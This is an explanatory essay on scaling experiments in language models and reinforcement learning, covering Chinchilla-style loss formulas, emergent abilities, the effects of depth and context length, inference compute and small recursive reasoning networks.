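Engineers can build one neural network design at many sizes, train every version on text from the same source and compare the results. Little changes besides the network's size, whereas biologists cannot enlarge an animal's brain and leave the rest of the animal unchanged. Such experiments therefore test the scaling claim more directly than any comparison of species, and researchers have run many of them on language models.

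### How a scaling experiment works

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a design and a source of text, and set some of the text aside for testing.
2. Train versions of the model that differ in their number of weights, their amount of training text, or both.
3. Measure each version's loss on the test text.
4. Fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the loss of larger models.

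To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln p over the whole test. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text with certainty.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When there was plenty of text, the loss depended on the number of weights, N, as follows:

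loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Each time the number of weights doubled, the loss was multiplied by about 0.95, and this pattern held across six orders of magnitude. By the same formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

Larger models also learned more from each token, so they reached a given loss with less text. But once a model was too large for its training text, adding weights helped less and less. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needed about five times as much text to avoid a performance penalty.

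### How much text a larger model needs

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who had ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times as large and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then built very large models but trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion weights.

In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. In one set of experiments, they fixed the training compute at nine different levels and varied the model size at each level, so larger models were trained on less text. At every level, a model of intermediate size had the lowest loss. Smaller models had too few weights, and larger ones used up the compute before they had learned enough.

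The best model size grew with the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the number of weights and the amount of training text in equal proportion, so with a hundred times more compute, they should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Engineers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made shorter training runs look less effective than they could have been.

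Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

This is evidence against the idea that more weights always make a better model. It is still compatible with the scaling claim, because the best size rises as developers obtain more compute and text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens for every weight, and notes that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. It adds that the rule minimises the loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Many developers train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models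 are cheaper to run.

### What ten times the weights would buy

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss of a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

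If a laboratory enlarged Chinchilla from 70 billion to 700 billion weights but trained it on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term would fall from 0.083 to 0.038 and the other two would stay the same. The predicted loss would fall from about 1.94 to 1.89, and the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.1%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper, where each dot's colour showed a model's loss, and refitted the formula. The published constants matched the points poorly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which increases the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants,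 as members of the original team later confirmed.

The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They imply that about 20 tokens per weight is best, in line with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. The published constants had implied about 70.

| Constants | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited weights | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
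|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Corrected | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.93 |
| Corrected | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Using ten times as many weights lowers the loss by about 0.045 with either set of constants. Using ten times as much text as well lowers it by a further 0.043, but training then takes a hundred times the original compute. Without more text, even a model of unlimited size could not reach a loss below 1.89 under the corrected formula.

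These predictions extend the formula well beyond the evidence, since the largest models used to fit it had about 16 billion weights. The model with 700 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens would also have only two tokens per weight. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the formula systematically misjudges the loss at the edges of the tested range because it treats the effects of size and text as independent. Adding one constant that links the two reduced its extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Although the direction of the effect is well established, the figures in the table are not reliable to the second decimal place.

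### Whether better prediction means more intelligence

A fall of 0.045 could be trivial or important, depending on how loss relates to intelligence. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak one is that loss falls as a power of training compute, which an experiment could refute by finding that the curve goes flat. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that nobody can refute the strong hypothesis until its supporters predict which abilities will appear and when.

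The usual argument for a link between prediction and intelligence is that good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that a model that predicts the next token well enough must have learned about the reality that produced the text. This is plausible when the next word is the murderer's name in a detective story, but weaker for most other words, which a model can often predict from grammar and common phrases.

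People's performance at predicting the next word suggests that this skill is quite different from intelligence. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where players guessed each token of a passage from the web and then saw the right answer. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Practice made little difference, since seven people who each made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

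The players were at some disadvantage because they were not used to dividing text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one. They did worse than a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, perhaps partly because people are bad at expressing their beliefs as precise probabilities.

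Yet people could write much more coherent text than those models. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor has to judge the probability of every way another writer might have continued it. Knowing obscure names and facts also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about knowledge and adds that a model could predict better than people and still be poor at planning.

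The scaling curves do not show which loss corresponds to human-level intelligence. A typical person's loss is similar to that of small models that nobody considers as intelligent as people. To use the curves as evidence for the scaling claim, researchers would need to know the loss at which a model could do research or run a company as well as people can, and the formulas cannot be used to calculate it. The experiments with human players show that a model can learn from human text and become better than humans at a task, but that task is narrow.

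Tests of particular skills measure ability more directly than loss does. Chinchilla had lower loss and also did better on such tests, so loss is a useful guide to ability when comparing similar models, though an imperfect one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) examined 66 tasks and found that performance improved steadily with scale on some but levelled off or declined on others. A standard formula's predictions of the models' accuracy were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points.

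### The dispute over sudden new abilities

On some tests, small language models do no better than chance and larger ones do well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They wrote that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models, and suggested that further scaling might add more. If it did, that would support the claim that scaling can raise intelligence above the human level.

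Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness comes from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. A researcher who accepts only perfect answers will see almost no progress and then a sudden leap, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the leap in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer's team counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial leaps in models that process images by choosing a suitable measure.

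This argument is about how predictable an ability is, not how useful it is. An accountant can't use a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, so going from 3% to 90% of totals correct is a large practical change. But if the underlying skill improves steadily, researchers can measure it in small models and estimate when larger ones will become useful.

Later experiments suggest that the scoring method explains only some of the sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only when the loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports abrupt changes in several continuous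 measures at once during the training of small models.

Sudden leaps in ability as models grow are partly due to chance. A random number called a seed determines the values of a model's weights before training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size with different seeds and found that some learned a task well while others hardly learned it, with few in between. As the models grew, the chance of a good result changed gradually. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden leap at a size where success has only become more likely.

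Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They compared language models from the Pythia family, which share the same general design, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. There were ten models at each size, each with a different random seed, and all were trained for the same number of steps. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each successful model, the ability appeared within a short stretch of training.

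The change took place in the attention step. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. When the ability appeared, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the matching place in the earlier sequence. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after this point into the version from just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could.

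This is one of the clearest demonstrations that size itself matters, because the models received the same amount of training. Adding weights made a model more likely to find the right pattern, and to find it early. However, some small models also found it, so the extra size wasn't essential. The tasks were also very simple, and the largest model had less than 1/400 as many weights as GPT-3.

In further experiments with artificial puzzles, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads to a model helped, but enlarging each head brought little benefit beyond a certain size. On one puzzle, they replaced attention with a different method of combining tokens, and the new design learned the correct pattern about ten times as efficiently. Enlarging the model had made that pattern only somewhat easier to learn. However, they saw the improvement from the new design on only this one artificial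 task.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

The loss curves suggest that each increase in size brings a smaller benefit than the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this can be misleading, because many useful tasks consist of a long series of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing H steps is p^H. The number of steps that it can complete with probability s is therefore:

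H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The improvement of 0.9 percentage points looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the model capable of tasks ten times as long. An increase from 80% to 80.9% would leave the task length at about three steps, so the benefit is large only for models that are already very accurate.

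Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 billion to 32 billion weights.

All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of giving the correct total. By the formula, a model whose chance falls to 50% after 15 turns has an average accuracy of only 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for significantly more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues also asked a model several times and combined its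 answers, but this did not match the gain from greater size.

The result supports part of the scaling claim, because larger models were more reliable at a task that every model knew how to do. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They tested at most four sizes from each model family, too few to fit a scaling law. In real work, a person or a model can usually notice and correct mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but there are also many more ways to go wrong. The experimenters used models that developers had already trained, so models of different sizes may differ in more than their number of weights.

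Adding a long list of numbers is also a modest achievement by human standards, but size alone did not enable models to do it in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning, managed 2,176.

### Why the loss falls so regularly

Researchers have several theories of why loss follows a power law. In one group of theories, a model learns separate skills or facts from most to least common, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones. The loss then follows a power law only if the frequencies of the skills or facts do too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism that depends less on the data.

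A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. The model can distinguish two tokens perfectly if their directions are perpendicular. But a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens and many concepts. It therefore uses directions that are only roughly perpendicular, which is called superposition. These directions overlap slightly, so a signal for one token also produces a faint signal for others.

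In a space of m dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√m. The error grows with the square of the overlap, which is 1/m:

- At a width of 100, the overlap is about 0.1 and its square is 0.01.
- At a width of 400, the overlap is about 0.05 and its square is 0.0025.

Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a very small network that only compressed and restored lists of features. When they discouraged superposition, the network represented the most common features and ignored the others, and its loss depended on how common the ignored features were. When they encouraged superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. After they subtracted the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the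 rest fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. They derived an exponent of 0.88 from the Chinchilla results.

The theory explains why wider models make fewer errors, but it also suggests that halving this part of the loss takes four times as many weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because it is inefficient, and suggest training methods that would help smaller models use superposition better.

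Their small network had no transformer layers, so it cannot explain the effect of depth. They note that language models with more than 70 billion weights seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, and they expect these models to follow a different pattern. The small network's agreement with real models could also be partly a coincidence, since developers usually increase width and depth together.

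### Finite text and tasks that size does not improve

At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 700 billion weights needs 14 trillion tokens of text, and one with 7 trillion weights needs 140 trillion. People have written only a finite amount of text, and much of it is repetitive or badly written. Once developers have used all the available text, the term B/D^b stops falling, however many weights they add. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger collections of high-quality text to be essential for further scaling.

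Developers can partly ease this limit. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that the best number of tokens per weight is lower for higher-quality text. Hoffmann and colleagues mention models that look up passages in a database, which in one case had about the same effect as ten times more training text. Neither method removes the loss E, which remains even with unlimited weights and text. Under the corrected formula, E already makes up 92% of Chinchilla's loss, although the remaining 8% may include errors on many of the words that are hardest to predict without reasoning.

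Wei and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), acknowledge that larger models also do worse at some tasks and that no model does better than chance at others. The running-total experiment suggests one way a model can get better at prediction without getting better at carrying out tasks. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made, even though each turn required only one simple addition.

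Increasing model size did not solve this problem. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at the hundredth turn when all the earlier answers were correct, but they still did worse when the earlier answers contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this results from training, because models learn to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of mistakes is another mistake. Two changes helped without making the models larger. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, and removing the earlier answers from the conversation reduced it.

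### Size in reinforcement learning

The Qwen3 reasoning models learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can be a point for each correct answer, so the system doesn't have to imitate text that people wrote. This matters for the possibility claim because such a system can find methods that no person has used, as programs for board games have done.

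Researchers know less about how reinforcement learning scales. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language modelling, describes earlier work on the subject as scarce. In its experiments, the best model size grew as a power law of training compute, as it does for language models. The best training settings, including the learning rate, were predictable in the same way. This supports the view that larger models are worth building when compute is plentiful, but a rule for the best size doesn't predict how capable the resulting system will be.

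Khatri and colleagues (2025), cited in *CoScale-RL* (2026), found that reinforcement learning scales differently from training on text. They could predict a model's final accuracy from the early part of its training. Such a prediction helps a laboratory decide whether to continue a training run, but it applies only to that model and the problems used in its training.

Reinforcement learning is also limited because a model that never solves a problem never receives a reward for it. *CoScale-RL* gives the model more worked solutions to the problems it cannot yet solve, and begins reinforcement learning on a problem only after the model sometimes succeeds at it. A larger model may succeed at more problems from the start. But a problem that nobody has solved has no worked solutions to copy, so the model would have to build up to it from easier problems or find its first success by searching.

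## Experiments that change depth, memory and time to think

A model's number of weights depends on several features of its design, so an experiment that raises only the total can't show which feature matters. Researchers have also changed features separately, by adding layers without widening them, giving a model longer texts, or letting a network of fixed size compute for longer before it answers.

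### Reinforcement learning with a thousand layers

Networks that control simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased the depth from 4 layers to 64 in ten tasks, and to 1,024 in one of them. In each task, the robot has to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze, and nobody shows it how to move or rewards it for partial progress.

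The robot learns with two networks, an actor that chooses its movements and a critic that estimates how likely each movement is to lead to the goal. The critic turns the robot's situation and movement into one list of numbers and the goal into another. Training brings the two lists closer together if the robot reached the goal state later in the same run, and moves them apart if the goal state comes from a different run.

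Wang and colleagues measured success by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Four-legged robot, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 times |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
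| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | About 1,000 times |

The largest ratios come from tasks in which the shallow network almost always failed. In the big maze, even the humanoid controlled by a 64-layer network spent only 6% of its time near the goal.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, which ranged from 8 layers in one maze to 64 in another. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid robot fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 layers it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, it still struggled at the wall with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to vault over.

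Extra weights alone do not explain these gains. In all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two changes, doubling a 4-layer network's depth to 8 layers helped more than widening it from 256 to 2,048 units per layer. Even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 2 million weights, far fewer than the 4-layer network with 2,048.

Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks did better only because they explored more and so collected better data. They let one network control the robot while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from the same record of its experience. When the controlling network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the controlling network was shallow, both learners did badly. Depth therefore helped networks both collect more varied experience and learn more from it.

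In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the four-legged robot only on journeys of up to 3 units and then gave it goals up to 6 units away. A 4-layer network reached only the nearest of these goals, but a 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest. This suggests that the deeper network could combine short journeys into a longer one.

This is good evidence that increasing an architectural parameter can produce new behaviour, but the effect depended on the training method. Three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms gained nothing from more than 4 layers. One of them, soft actor-critic, learned the two humanoid mazes faster than the deep networks, which only caught up later. Extra depth was therefore not necessary to solve those mazes. When the networks learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring, going from 4 to 64 layers greatly reduced performance in two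 of three tasks.

Wang and colleagues also did not hold training compute fixed. In the U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. In that largest run, the critic had 1,024 layers but the actor had only 512, because training became unstable when the actor was deeper. None of the tasks is difficult for a person, so the experiment supports the scaling claim only below the human level.

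### How language models use their layers

Deeper language models also tend to perform better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found this among 132 openly available models, even after allowing for other differences in scale. They then asked whether the extra layers do new kinds of computation or split the same computation into smaller steps.

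In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers kept for each token. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each addition relative to the running total in the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The additions became much smaller about halfway through the network, except in the last few layers. Removing a single layer from the second half had little effect on the calculations in later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens, but it did affect the prediction of the next token. The second-half layers were therefore useful, but mainly for adjusting probabilities that the first half had already worked out.

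A model that used its layers to solve a problem in stages should use its later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty, or in questions that required different numbers of steps. They had only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the larger model's internal numbers from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, such as a quarter of the way through each model. If the larger model had used its extra layers for something new, some of them should have had no good match. It seemed instead to spread the smaller model's calculation over more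 layers, which can still give better answers. The results may differ from those of the robot experiments partly because Wang and colleagues mainly measured behaviour, while Csordás and colleagues looked inside the models.

### Why later layers contribute less

Part of the explanation is mathematical. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a network in which every layer adds a change of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. After L layers, the running total has a typical length of:

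length = √L

After 4 layers the total has a length of 2, so the next layer's addition is half as long. After 100 layers the total has a length of 10, so the next addition is a tenth as long. Later layers could make up for this with larger outputs, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training methods discourage the large weights this would require.

Sun and colleagues called the problem the "curse of depth" in 2025 work that *IMU-1* (2026) summarises. They proposed dividing a signal inside each layer by the square root of the layer's position, which limits the growth of the total. The results have been mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this remedy did not lead models to use their later layers more. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use them more.

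*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. In the deeper models, each layer was less useful and more redundant. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found underused layers in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, including some trained to write out their reasoning.

Extra layers can reduce the loss without doing anything new. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Similarly, averaging twice as many measurements halves the mean squared error if the errors are independent, even though every measurement is of the same kind.

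Better designs may let networks benefit more from extra depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained language models with up to 512 layers. One common arrangement stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512, and another failed to train at 192 layers or more. A new design, which widens the running list of numbers instead of damping the additions to it, had the lowest loss at every depth. The depth at which a network stops improving therefore depends on its design, though a lower loss doesn't show that the layers were solving problems in stages.

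Designers can also reuse the same layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a standard transformer and a model with shared layers on mathematics problems, and the model with shared layers made more use of its depth. Both models also used more layers for later steps of a calculation, which Llama had not done, so training matters as well as architecture. The theorems on depth described earlier show that a deeper transformer can solve problems that a shallower one cannot, but ordinary training on text does not seem to make full use of that ability.

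### Working memory and the context window

Human working memory and a language model's context window are measured in different units. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory holds about four items, each of which can be a chunk as large as a whole chess opening. Some language models accept a million tokens, but a token is often only part of a word. The ratio of 250,000 to one between these figures therefore doesn't measure how much more memory a model has than a person. It also leaves out what people remember without holding it in working memory, such as much of the plot of a novel they are reading.

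In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) also distinguishes storing information from actively maintaining it. Working memory keeps selected information available for the current task, changes it when necessary and protects it from distraction. A context window accumulates everything that enters it, and the attention step looks up whatever seems relevant. A longer window gives the model more to look up but doesn't improve how it selects what to maintain.

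For example, in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the numbers fit easily in Kimi K2's context window. Without written reasoning, the model still failed because it had to combine them in a single pass.

Written reasoning can partly fill the gap. A model that writes down a subtotal and uses it in the next step is maintaining and updating information, as long as it can retrieve the latest value it wrote.

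### Whether models can use a full window

A common test of long context windows hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asks the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises the test because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text and so easy to find. The question also often repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words.

NoLiMa ("no literal matching"), a 2025 test, removes most of these shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

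*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small open models on NoLiMa and tried several ways to help them use long texts. The most successful method uses the question to adjust how the model encodes token positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
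|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, changed positions | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, changed positions | 38.0 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 8.3 |

The unmodified Qwen3-4B scored two-thirds lower at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000, in a test that went up to 32,000. The new method beat four others at every length without adding weights or lengthening the window, but accuracy still fell by about half or more between the shortest texts and the longest. On an easier question-answering task, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 77.0% at 32,000, so how much of a window a model can use depends on the task. These models have only 4 billion and 7 billion weights, so their scores don't show what the largest systems can do.

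Researchers disagree about the main cause of such failures. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, made models cite the sentences they relied on, and attributed the failures mainly to models not finding the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concluded that long texts lower performance even when a model finds what it needs. A search tool could solve much of the problem if the main difficulty is finding the passage, but if length itself lowers performance, the model would also have to discard most of the text before reasoning about the rest.

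A context window larger than any person's working memory is therefore weak evidence for the possibility claim. Bostrom's suggestion about larger working memories depends on a mind grasping many related facts at once. NoLiMa requires much less, because the answer depends on a single hidden sentence.

### Trading size for time

Inference compute depends on both the number of weights and the number of tokens written, so a model with 7 billion weights that writes 10,000 tokens does about as much computation as one with 70 billion weights that writes 1,000. Which model answers better depends on the problem. Charlie Snell and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, cited in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), that extra inference compute can be more effective than extra weights if the model uses it well.

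A model can use the extra compute to try a problem many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each try is independent. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 tries is right about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 tries about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over 101 tries is right about 2% of the time. Voting can make a model give its usual answer more consistently, but it can't correct a mistake the model usually makes.

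Repeated tries are more useful when something can check the answers, such as a program that tests whether a proof is valid. A model that succeeds on 5% of its tries then has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 100 tries. If the model never succeeds, more tries don't help, but a larger model might, by raising the chance of success above zero.

Written reasoning can do more than voting because each step can use the results of earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it makes up for the way language models use their layers, since a model that doesn't solve a problem in stages internally can do so in writing. But they note that the model has to express its intermediate results in words or symbols, and that it may not learn to write out steps that people usually leave out.

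### The collapse on harder puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested the limits of written reasoning on puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, such as disks, blocks or checkers. They compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that do not. One pair was DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, and V3, which does not. The two share one architecture, so the comparison varied the reasoning but not the size.

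On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models failed at a higher difficulty than the others.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the scores measured more than reasoning. Some puzzles had no solution, and others required answers so long that models ran into limits on their output. The comment also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. According to the acknowledgements, the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the text.

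The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, shows how much length can matter. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has:

moves = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and 32,767 with fifteen, although the same simple rule gives every move. At ten tokens per move, the solution would be about 330,000 tokens long for fifteen disks but only about 10,000 for ten, so a limit on output is a much weaker explanation for a model's failure on ten disks.

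Occasional errors could also cause a collapse. Sinha and colleagues' formula for long tasks gives a model that gets 99.9% of moves right a 36% chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle without an error, and practically no chance of completing the fifteen-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Its score would fall to zero even though its method was correct. A person writing out that many moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

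The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints all the moves, which would separate knowing how to solve the puzzle from carrying out the solution. But carrying out a long plan without mistakes is also useful, and Apple's experiment did find a limit on how reliably those models could do it without tools. The experiment does not establish a limit on reasoning itself, and it provides little evidence about whether a larger model would have that reliability limit, because the researchers did not vary model size.

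### A network with seven million weights

Small networks can also gain from repeated computation. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 gives two or three examples of how one coloured grid changes into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million weights, scored 40.3% on these puzzles in 2025 and challenged the belief that reasoning requires a large model.

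Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified that design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. It works as follows:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a list of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. It updates the scratch paper six times, using the puzzle and the current answer.
3. It uses the scratch paper to revise the answer.
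4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times, which makes one round of improvement, and performs up to 16 rounds.

Each round runs two layers 21 times, which is equivalent to 42 layers, so sixteen rounds are equivalent to 672. The model has very few weights, but it performs more steps in sequence than GPT-3 does in a single pass through its 96 layers.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
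| Network of similar type, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
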